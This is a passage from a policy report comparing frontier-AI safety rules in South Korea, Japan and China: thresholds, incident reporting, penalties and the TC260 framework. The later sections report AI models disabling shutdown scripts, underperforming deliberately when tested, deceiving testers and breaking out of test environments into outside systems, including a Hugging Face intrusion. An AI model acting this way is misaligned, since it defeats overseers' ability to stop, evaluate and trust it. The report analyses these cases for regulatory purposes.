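The draft notice would also require an operator to tell the ministry about an AI-related safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Within seven days of that first report, the operator would have to describe its initial response, and within fifteen days it would have to explain the cause, the scale of the harm, its follow-up measures and its plan to prevent a repeat.

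These deadlines are stricter than those in the EU Code, which allows at least two days for a first report. BSA calls the 24-hour limit out of step with other regimes, but it also notes that California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within fifteen days otherwise. The Korean draft is unusual because it applies the 24-hour deadline to every incident.

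BSA's objection to the draft's definition of an incident is stronger. The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk is "actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, because of a malfunction or similar cause. The first condition could be too broad. If an operator has listed inaccurate answers as a risk to someone's rights, each harmful error might count as a reportable incident. BSA warns that this would reward operators for assessing fewer risks. It wants the ministry to name serious harms, such as death or major property damage, and to start the reporting period only after an operator has confirmed an incident.

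Naming the harms would help. Waiting for confirmation before reporting is riskier, because an operator that investigates slowly would also report slowly. A short first notice that the operator could correct later would address most of the uncertainty without giving the operator a reason to delay its investigation.

The definition may also be too narrow to cover the cases that most concern frontier regulators. If a model accurately answers someone planning an attack, it has not obviously malfunctioned, and it is unclear whether the draft's "similar cause" would cover this. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody appears to have suffered the kind of injury described in the first half of the definition, so a company could argue that it never had to report the incident to the ministry. The EU Code, by contrast, lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

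### Sanctions, and a year without most of them

According to DLA Piper, an operator that breaches Article 32 faces a fine only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can investigate under Article 40 if it learns of a possible violation or receives a complaint, and can issue the order if it finds a violation. The fine is up to 30 million won, or about US$21,000 at Cooley's exchange rate.

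Companies can also be fined up to the same maximum, without a prior order, for failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, or for failing to appoint a required domestic representative. A company can therefore be fined immediately for omitting a notice about its chatbot, but not for skipping a frontier model's risk assessment. Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as a finable act.

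The maximum fine in the EU is at least €15 million, hundreds of times higher than South Korea's 30 million won, which is trivial for a company that trains models on this scale. The order itself could matter more, depending on its scope. DLA Piper describes an order to suspend or correct the violating action. Cooley describes a power to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would cost a large provider far more than the fine. But the penalty for ignoring even that order is the same 30 million won, so a company's incentive to comply depends partly on how much it values its standing in the Korean market.

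According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US government's International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally defer both investigations and fines during a grace period of at least one year. The exception is for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so the grace period would end in January 2027 at the earliest.

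The duties are in force during this period. But an order normally follows an investigation, and a fine under Article 32 follows a disobeyed order, so deferring investigations usually defers orders and fines too. The template is also meant to stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, whereas in the first year the ministry generally waits for serious harm before it investigates.

### How the Act reaches foreign companies

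The Act applies to AI systems outside South Korea if they affect its market or users, with an exception for national security. A foreign operator without an address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions, as the International Trade Administration lists them:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
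- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year

The rule may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order. According to Cooley, the representative answers the government's inquiries and handles safety reports.

These conditions depend on the size of a business, not the power of its model. A small laboratory could train a model above 10^26 FLOP, offer it in South Korea and fall below all three thresholds in its first year. It would still be subject to the duties in Article 32, but the ministry would have nobody in the country to ask about them. This is unlikely to be a problem for the large American developers, which either have Korean offices or easily meet the revenue test.

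### Amendments in 2026

The government and parliament have changed the Act several times, mostly in places that do not affect frontier models. An amendment passed in late December 2025 reorganised the national AI committee and defined training data, among other things. The government amended the enforcement decree again in July 2026 to match. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes provisions on groups with poor access to AI and on public purchasing. In October, the news agency Newspim reported that an amendment on sharing training data from government projects had passed.

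Article 32 itself may change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group with members from industry, universities and civil society to look for ways to improve the Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the duties should attach to models or to finished systems, and who should bear them. Those are nearly all the basic choices in the article. BSA argues that the ministry should not finalise the safety notice until the group has finished, because companies would otherwise prepare for rules that might soon change. Waiting would leave covered operators, if there are any, still without binding instructions or a deadline for reporting incidents.

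Some members of parliament are also seeking stricter rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed that the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven others would require businesses to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

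The sponsors of Kim Sung-won's bill argue that the present law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks adequate safety management for high-risk models. Article 32 was written for roughly that purpose, but they evidently consider it inadequate. Their bill would also move South Korea away from the template, because officials would select the dangerous models, whereas under the template developers test their own models against thresholds. Both bills were still at an early stage in parliament when 안 wrote.

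### Too weak, or the wrong tools

Korean and international civil-society groups think the Act binds too few companies, and their complaints are mostly about high-impact AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports criticism that the draft decree defined the regulated systems too narrowly, added no new sectors and left out what critics call surveillance AI. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published a critique that faults the Act for prohibiting no AI practices and asks how job seekers could recognise bias in a recruitment tool. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article on the draft decree, Min also argues that the Act is weak.

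Critics of the high-impact rules say that the government covered too few uses. This criticism applies more strongly to the frontier rules in Article 32, which the government itself expected to cover nothing at first. A high threshold is defensible if larger models are coming and the duties are ready for them. It is harder to defend here because the notice explaining the duties was still a draft seven months after the Act took effect.

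Industry groups and some think tanks make nearly the opposite complaint. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, praises the Act's support for industry but considers its regulatory part a misdiagnosis. ITIF's Korean report, *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), argues that compute thresholds, labelling rules and process-based reporting for high-impact AI add administrative work without making companies more accountable. The English version, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (ITIF, 2025), calls for parliament to fix "blunt regulatory triggers" and overly broad definitions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) focused on the transparency rules, the procedure for deciding which systems are high-impact, and impact assessments.

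ITIF is right that compute is a crude measure, since two models with the same training compute can have very different abilities. Article 32 partly answers this objection by also requiring two other conditions, which exclude large models that pose little danger. But it would still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute. A test based on abilities would serve both sets of critics better, though someone would have to evaluate a model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

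The criticism that the reports are mere paperwork is harder to dismiss. A report to the minister can improve safety if it shows whether a developer kept a commitment it could have broken. Without thresholds, an operator can describe its risks and safeguards accurately and still leave the ministry with no fixed standard for judging them. ITIF wants less reporting, but this weakness could also be a reason to add thresholds.

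The ministry has answered these critics mainly by going slowly. It describes its approach as "minimum regulation", offers the grace period and runs a help desk. When it launched the working group, it acknowledged that some of the opinions it received needed further consultation or changes to the law. In September 2026 the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that the ministry was revising its guideline on high-impact AI to make companies' duties clearer. The revision responds to complaints about vagueness, but not about narrow scope.

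*배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports a broader defence that Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, gave that month. Bae wants South Korea to accelerate AI research and industrial use while having brakes that work. In his view, a leading country moderating its pace is very different from a country slowing down while it is still trying to catch up. This explains why the government prefers light rules for domestic companies, but it is a weaker reason for light rules on foreign frontier developers, which are not trying to catch up.

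By September, the help desk had received 461 online queries, of which 212 (46 percent) concerned the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Those duties include labelling AI-generated content, which affects thousands of ordinary businesses, while Article 32 might affect a handful.

### The seven elements in Korean law

The fairest comparison for Article 32 is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, since both are binding statutory provisions. Both require providers to assess and mitigate risks and to deal with incidents. Article 55 is more explicit about adversarial testing and cybersecurity, and it requires incident reporting in the statute itself. Article 32 expressly requires providers to submit results to a minister. Neither article sets thresholds in advance or includes a rule against proceeding. In Europe, only the Code does so. The South Korean draft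 notice that BSA describes would add incident deadlines and rules for counting compute, but no equivalent of the Code's risk tiers.

The minister can order a suspension only after a violation of the Act, so this power does not replace the template's rule, which bars a developer from proceeding if it still finds the risk too high after following every procedure.

| Element | Status in South Korea | What the rules contain |
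|---|---|---|
| Test of which models the rules cover | Required | Three conditions in the decree, including at least 10^26 FLOP |
| Written safety framework | Required in part | A risk management system and a submission of results, but no framework that fixes the response to each level of risk |
| Evaluation for severe risks | Required | Identification and assessment across the life cycle, without a list of named dangers |
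| Risk thresholds set in advance | Absent | Neither Article 32 nor the decree requires them; 10^26 FLOP decides coverage only |
| Mitigations tied to the thresholds, including not proceeding | Absent | A general duty to mitigate, without the link to thresholds or the rule against proceeding |
| Disclosure to the public or a regulator | Required | Results go to the minister, with no duty to publish |
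| Serious-incident reporting | Required in part | Monitoring and response are binding; the 24-hour, 7-day and 15-day reports were still in draft in August 2026 |

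## Does Japan's voluntary system do the same work?

Japan's voluntary system covers only part of the Western template. Its current rules encourage developers to evaluate advanced models, manage their risks and share information about incidents. They do not include setting risk thresholds in advance, and developers face no penalty for ignoring the rules. In November 2026 the Japanese government decided that the rules were too weak for the most capable models and outlined an amendment with binding duties. The bill had not reached parliament by the end of that month, so the voluntary system is still in force.

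### What the AI Promotion Act asks of businesses

According to a Cabinet Office summary of the Act (2025), Japan passed the law because the country was behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the technology. The Act supplements the criminal code and industry-specific laws, which still deal with most harm from AI. Its principles treat AI as important to the economy and national security, and call for stronger research, international competitiveness, transparency and a leading role for Japan in international cooperation.

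Most of the Act concerns the government. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every minister joins, and requires a national plan. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* classes the Act as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets basic policy and leaves detailed rules to later legislation.

Article 7, the main provision on companies, covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, according to the official English text from Japanese Law Translation. These businesses have a legal duty to cooperate with national and local government policy. But what the duty requires depends on what the government asks for, and the Act has no penalty for refusing.

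Article 16 sets out the state's own powers. Officials gather information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad. They analyse cases in which someone has used AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way and infringed people's rights. They can then offer businesses guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) points out that the Act does not define those measures and suggests that companies may want to follow official guidance partly to avoid facing them. The phrase probably does not cover binding orders, since the government is now asking parliament for the power to issue them.

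Publicity is the remaining source of pressure on companies. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that the government may disclose relevant information to the public, which could embarrass a company that ignored advice. When the bill went to parliament, the press reported that officials might name such companies. Clifford Chance observes that the guidelines that followed do not mention naming.

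### The guidelines under the Act

The AI Strategic Headquarters issued its appropriateness guidelines on 19 December 2025. They apply to everyone from ministries to ordinary citizens, including foreign companies that provide AI services in Japan. They do not define "appropriateness". Each organisation decides what to do based on its role, the system and the system's intended use.

The advice to developers and other businesses is more specific. Clifford Chance's summary lists a management system in line with international standards, explanations of where training data came from, and plans for keeping a business running if an AI system fails. On safety, companies should identify, assess and mitigate the risk of unlawful use. They should also apply current techniques to prevent inappropriate outputs and deal with unintended behaviour.

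A frontier developer could follow all of these guidelines and still have no safety framework of the kind companies promised at the Seoul summit. The guidelines call for reducing risk, but not for deciding beforehand which test results would stop a release.

Two ministries publish a longer document, the AI Guidelines for Business. Its first version, of April 2024, already asked developers of the most advanced systems to follow the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process. The ministries released version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to a guide to the changes published by the company TIMEWELL. An expert group has been revising the chapter on AI risks since August. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that the group had moved from a list of risks to a draft classification by its third meeting, on 26 October. The group's support officials kept their briefing papers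 confidential for all three meetings, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much space the new chapter will give to severe risks.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The Hiroshima code contains the advice closest to the template. The G7 published it in October 2023, seven months before the Seoul commitments, and it lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and during deployment, look for misuse and incidents afterwards, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. They should also adopt and disclose risk management policies and share incident information with governments and other developers.

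The code names several of the dangers that the EU Code later made every signatory examine, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. It also mentions models that copy themselves. It is more specific about dangers than Article 32 of South Korea's Act, which names none.

Under the code, developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. But the code contains no thresholds and no request that developers set their own. If two companies tested their models for biological weapons risk and got the same worrying result, one could release its model and the other could hold it back, and both could say they had followed the code.

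The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. A company answers a standard set of questions about its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations reported in the first round that year, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. Not all of them build frontier models. The answers describe how each company looks for risks, tests and secures its systems, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and assigns responsibility internally.

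These reports are useful for comparing companies, but unlike the EU Code's Model Reports, they mostly describe a company's general practices. A regulator could learn from one that a developer tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, without learning how its newest model performed.

### What the Second AI Basic Plan added

The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it less than seven months later. The drafters of the second plan had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they described the growing risk of cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

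The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) calls its approach "responsible agile governance". The approach combines quick revision of guidance, technical controls built into AI systems, and clearer responsibility inside the organisations that use them. The plan also commits the government to using its Article 16 powers more quickly and to reviewing the AI Act "proactively and continuously".

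The largest practical change concerns Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government set it up in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the plan, AISI will carry out "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter events that threaten national security. It will also collect information on models' cyber abilities and share vulnerability and incident reports internationally. The government promises it more technical staff, better evaluation facilities, and a way to pass its results to the ministries that write rules.

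The plan would give Japan a public body that does its own testing, which the template doesn't require. A regulator with its own results depends less on what developers report about their models. However, the plan does not oblige developers to give AISI access. AISI can test a released model as any customer could, but it needs the developer's agreement to test one before release or with its safeguards removed. A government learns most about what a model could do from those two kinds of test.

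Limited funding may also constrain the work. White & Case reports that the draft AI budget for fiscal year 2026 was 502.7 billion yen, of which 1.1 billion, or about 0.2 percent, was for governance. Nearly 90 percent was for building Japan's ability to develop AI. The government drew up that budget before it promised to strengthen AISI, so the next one will better show how serious it is about that promise.

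The plan's governance section does not require frontier developers to report to the government. The proposal for such a requirement came in the autumn, from the review of the Act.

### The case for relying on cooperation

Speed is the best argument for Japan's design. The government issued two national plans, a set of guidelines and a revision of its business guidance within eight months, while South Korea's notice on Article 32 was still a draft in late August. Officials can rewrite guidance in a few months, which suits AI because its main dangers may be different next year.

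This speed has left little time for consultation, though. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained in June that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft plan. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the appropriateness guidelines. The government has particular reason to consult companies first because it relies on their cooperation.

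A second argument is that companies may tell more to officials who cannot punish them. A developer that finds an alarming ability in its model might call AISI early if the call carries no legal risk. If it feared a fine, it might instead consult its lawyers and say as little as possible.

Voluntary guidance can also gain some force through other laws. Clifford Chance expects that if an AI system causes harm and shareholders blame the company's directors, having followed the guidelines would count in the directors' favour. Banks and ministries may also prefer suppliers that follow the guidelines. These pressures work best on companies with Japanese directors, shareholders and customers, and less well on an American developer that earns most of its income elsewhere.

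### When a developer declines

A Cabinet Office working group on the AI Act recorded in an outline of 18 November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is the most important evidence against the voluntary design, because these inquiries are the Act's strongest tool and companies can ignore them.

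The working group did not say which companies refused or what the inquiries were about. Refusing to discuss fake images would be less alarming than refusing to discuss biological weapons. But the same legal weakness applies to both, and a company with something serious to hide has more reason to refuse.

Members of the group had identified other problems at their first meeting, on 28 October. 日本時事新聞's report on the group's first draft (2026) summarises the official minutes, which do not name the speakers. One opinion was that voluntary information-gathering works in some places and not in others, and that the law may now need to require some disclosures. Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, so members asked whether the state should be able to demand a report when harm is only a possibility. They also noted that the laws for particular industries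 regulate the use of AI but not the development and testing of models.

The timing problem is a serious one for frontier AI, because no court can make up for an attack that kills thousands of people.

Voluntary rules also favour the companies that ignore them. Careful testing costs money and may delay a release, so a competitor that skips it can get to market sooner. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group on 11 November that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient, and it supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since rules close to its existing practice would cost it less than they would cost its rivals. But the duties it asked for, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, would bind it too.

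A foreign developer that disobeys a lawful order risks losing Japanese customers and its standing with other regulators, but it risks very little by ignoring advice. Supporters of the current system fairly reply that Japan may struggle to enforce any law against a company across the Pacific. Several members of the group worried that binding rules would then burden only domestic firms, but this is an argument for enforcing the rules well.

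The voluntary system still looks reasonable for most uses of AI, because existing laws cover much of the harm and companies can usually correct their mistakes. That reasoning fails for the few models that could cause a disaster, because the public's safety then depends on every developer, including the least cooperative.

The government has made almost the same distinction. In the first draft, officials separated AI systems above a certain level of performance from all others, and a few specific risks from the rest. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system poses one of those specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

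### The amendment outlined in November 2026

On 27 November, a government panel presented the outline of a bill to amend the Act. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press carried by Tuoi Tre News. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish businesses that disobey the orders. According to Jiji, the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

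Another agency, Kyodo, described a safety duty that goes beyond cyberattacks, according to *日本拟修改人工智能法* from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Companies would have to make their systems refuse questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to prevent their systems from breaking into another company's servers without anyone intending it, which is close to what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July.

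Suppose a popular chatbot explains how to make a dangerous pathogen. The government could first demand information from the provider. If it found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend improvements, then order them if the provider did nothing, and only then impose a penalty. The working group called these penalties "indirect" because a company would be punished for ignoring the government, not for having poor safeguards. South Korea's Article 32 works similarly.

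The 18 November outline left the size of the penalties open. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. These details are uncertain because the Jiji and Kyodo accounts do not give them. If the reported fine is right, the maximum would be about thirty times South Korea's, but still tiny compared with the EU's.

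The law would cover a model only if its abilities could play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. It would apply to foreign and domestic providers on the same terms. The working group has not set a figure for either test. Its papers compare the compute thresholds in Europe and California. However, one opinion at the first meeting was that developers will need less and less compute to reach a given ability, so the law should also include a direct test of abilities. Such a test could also cover dangerous models below the Korean compute threshold.

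The outline is also more sensible than South Korea's draft notice about companies that build on someone else's model. The original provider would normally be responsible for safety, and the working group advised caution about placing the same duties on a company that only adds a compliant model to its own product.

The law might not apply early enough. Its duties fall on companies that provide AI services, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. Because the law concerns services that people in Japan already use, it might not cover a similar accident with an unreleased model. Google asked the working group to avoid any duties that apply before a company offers a model, and to limit incident reports mainly to cases that caused serious damage in Japan. If the government accepts both requests, the amendment will help it respond to accidents but do little to prevent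 them.

Anthropic asked for one evaluation and one report that every country would accept, and suggested counting a Hiroshima report towards a legal reporting duty. This would save companies work and reward those that already report. But officials would first need to add questions about individual models to the report, or the law would only require companies to repeat what they already publish.

Even with the amendment, Japan would have only part of the template. The outline would require safeguards and incident reports and expand AISI's role. None of the accounts mentions a written safety framework, thresholds that a developer sets in advance, or a promise to withhold a model that crosses one. Officials would not judge whether safeguards were good enough until a service had reached the public.

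The government planned to settle its full reform by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's earlier report (2026), and Faisal expects the bill to go to parliament in 2027. Much could change before then, particularly the definition of a covered model.

### The seven elements in Japan

"Recommended" in this table means Japan's guidelines or the Hiroshima code encourage but do not require the element. The last column describes the November 2026 outline, which is not yet law.

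| Element | Status in Japan | What the current rules contain | What the amendment would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of which models the rules cover | Recommended in part | The Hiroshima code addresses the most advanced systems, without a precise test | A test of abilities and use in Japan, with details undecided |
| Written safety framework | Recommended in part | Risk management policies, but no set response to each level of risk | Nothing reported |
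| Evaluation for severe risks | Recommended | The Hiroshima code names weapons, cyber and other dangers | A larger role for AISI, but no reported duty on developers to evaluate |
| Risk thresholds set in advance | Absent | No request that developers set them | Nothing reported |
| Mitigations tied to the thresholds, including not proceeding | Absent | General advice to reduce risk and avoid dangerous deployment | Required safeguards, without a link to thresholds |
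| Disclosure to the public or a regulator | Recommended | Hiroshima reports, and a duty to cooperate that has no penalty | Reports to the government on demand, with penalties for refusing |
| Serious-incident reporting | Recommended | The Hiroshima code asks developers to share information on incidents | Required reports of serious incidents |

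## Does China's safety framework cover the same risks by other means?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers several of the dangers listed in the EU Code, including AI that escapes human control or carries out large cyberattacks. Under the Western template, a developer sets limits for its own models and promises to respect them, while the Chinese framework sorts AI systems into grades of risk, and regulators and standards bodies largely decide what each grade requires. The framework is not binding. China's binding rules can keep an AI service from the public, but mainly because of the content it might produce.

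TC260 published the current version, Framework 3.0, on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website. CAC also oversees the process for launching generative AI services to the Chinese public. Chinese companies therefore have more reason to follow its guidance than Japanese companies have to follow their government's.

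### Three classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by origin. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, including its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or it goes wrong in use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

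The inherent class ranges from everyday faults, such as invented facts and badly labelled training data, to some of the most worrying behaviour in frontier research, including models taking system permissions without authorisation, getting round safeguards, deceiving their testers and hiding their capabilities. TC260 gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others, trying to raise their scores, broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely matches what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face two months earlier.

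TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety evaluations harder to trust. Unreliable evaluations are also a problem for the Western template, because a risk threshold works only if tests can show that a model has crossed it. A model that conceals its abilities could appear to be below every threshold.

Version 3.0 gives agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) and embodied AI, such as robots, separate categories among application risks. An agent might have too many permissions, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on false information planted in its memory. A robot might misread its surroundings and injure someone, and a fault in one machine could spread through a fleet.

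Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in an interview with the state broadcaster, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said regulators used to worry about real-world behaviour moving online, but an agent's online actions can now cause harm in the physical world.

The cyberattack category comes closest to the EU Code. TC260 warns that attackers can now run complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules may fail against AI that keeps changing its methods. It also describes an agent that attacks a network without being asked while pursuing a legitimate task. In severe cases, TC260 expects large incidents without warning.

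One entry has no counterpart in the EU Code. TC260 says "certain countries" create a safety risk by using export controls and technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software and services. This evidently refers to American chip controls. Losing access to software updates could make a developer's systems less secure, but the entry is mostly about China's economic independence. The framework's idea of safety is therefore much broader than the template's, which is limited to severe harm from models.

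### What changed between 2024 and 2026

TC260 has revised the framework every September. Version 2.0 kept the first version's overall structure but refined its risk classification and added principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 3.0 still classifies risks, matches them with technical measures and then adds governance measures.

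The framework has covered loss of control since its first version. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) described a future in which AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* that this version dealt with frontier risks substantially. Version 2.0 added practical measures. Sheehan and Singer report that it called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. Version 3.0, two years after the first, adds reports of models that resisted shutdown and deceived testers.

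The framework also uses strong language about self-improving AI. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. It answers only that the matter needs attention and vigilance, and the preface doesn't specify when a developer should slow down.

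The warnings about weapons became more specific in 2025. The first version noted that AI could help people without expertise design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In version 2.0, TC260 explained how extremists might do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. It recommended that developers exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data. Version 3.0 updates the earlier list of risks, so these warnings presumably still apply. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026, a few days before version 3.0 was released, that China's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

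Filtering the training data has an advantage over the template's approach because it can prevent a dangerous ability from developing. But a developer has to know in advance which material is dangerous, and a model might work out a harmful procedure from ordinary textbooks. Someone could also train the missing knowledge back into a model whose weights are public. So a developer would still need to test the finished model and decide what to do if the filter failed.

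That problem is especially important in China, where many leading developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks. TC260 warned that a flaw in one open model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". It proposed only to strengthen assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

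Version 3.0 explains more clearly that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models, because their developers write the safety rules alone, outsiders struggle to check them, and users cannot adjust them. Criticising both kinds of model suits China, which has done well from open models.

According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a longer text of Wen's interview, version 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models. Such rules can deter a legitimate business from removing safeguards, but they will do little to stop a criminal. The EU Code can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but doing so is nearly impossible once thousands of people have copied the weights. The safety of open models therefore depends almost entirely on the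 decision made before release, where the Chinese framework appears weakest.

### How the framework grades and manages risk

The framework matches technical countermeasures to each of the three classes of risk. It also recommends governance measures, such as stronger safety management and "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under official supervision. Separate guidelines cover people who develop models, build applications, operate them and use them. The guidelines for model developers take up about two pages of the Chinese text, while Appendix 2, on managing the risks of agents, takes up about nine, which gives some idea of TC260's priorities.

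Appendix 1 sets out TC260's principles for grading a system by its setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, and for matching safeguards to the grade. If a hospital used a model to recommend drug doses and a cinema used the same model to describe films, the hospital's system would get a higher grade and need stronger safeguards because its mistakes could kill someone.

This grading works well for ordinary risks, but less well for frontier AI. If the model can help someone make a pathogen, the cinema's version is dangerous too. The factor for level of intelligence might raise the grade of both systems, but general intelligence is a poor measure of one dangerous ability. A fairly small model trained on biological data could be more useful to an attacker than a much larger general model.

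Another difficulty is deciding who should assess each risk. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 called on sector regulators to adapt the grading to their own fields. A health ministry can decide what makes a medical system dangerous, but it is much less clear which ministry would assess a general model's ability to help with a weapons attack, since that risk is not specific to any one industry.

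Chinese officials want outsiders to check companies' work. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, describes oversight that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Testing would continue throughout an AI system's life and change as the technology does. On paper this is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which don't provide for an inspector.

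In practice, much of the system is still missing, and regulators can do little with spot checks until reliable tests exist. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, says in the same report that China lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Sheehan and Singer also judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

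### Framework 3.0 beside the EU Code

The EU Code places its duties on one company, the provider of a model with systemic risk. TC260 divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users, and also gives roles to the government, industry bodies and the public. The Code might not cover someone who strips the safeguards from an open model, but the Chinese approach does. However, it also lets participants blame each other more easily if a model causes a disaster.

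The framework applies to AI in general, from faulty robots to frontier models, so it needs no trigger to decide which systems it covers. According to the GCSP article, it includes a compute threshold near 10^26 FLOP. Any such threshold would help determine a system's grade, whereas in Europe and South Korea compute helps determine whether the special duties apply.

The two documents differ most over thresholds set in advance. Under the Code, a developer defines tiers by what its model can do and writes them down before seeing the test results. Officials set the Chinese grades, and two of the three factors concern how people use a system, which a developer may not know when it finishes training. TC260 also wants China to study "consensus norms" for catastrophic AI risks, so it evidently does not think agreed limits exist yet.

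A developer under the Code must also decide whether to go ahead with a model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, includes a structured process for this decision in its sample safety framework, which is based on the Code and California's SB 53. The nearest Chinese principle is that there should be timely measures against risks to the public, national security and "human survival and development". It doesn't specify who should act or whether the measures include holding back a model. None of the official accounts of version 3.0 describes developers promising to do so.

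The circuit breakers in version 2.0 would stop a system that is already running, which is different from deciding not to release it. They could fail if the model interferes with them, a risk that withholding release avoids. TC260's own examples include models that disabled their shutdown scripts.

The Code requires companies to send the AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results. The accounts of version 3.0 describe looser information sharing. Tang Ning, of an alliance of Chinese cybersecurity companies, wants industry bodies to publish case studies and pass incident notices to customers and security firms. That would help a bank defend itself against a new kind of attack, but would not give a regulator the evidence to judge whether the next model is safe to release.

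### The binding rules

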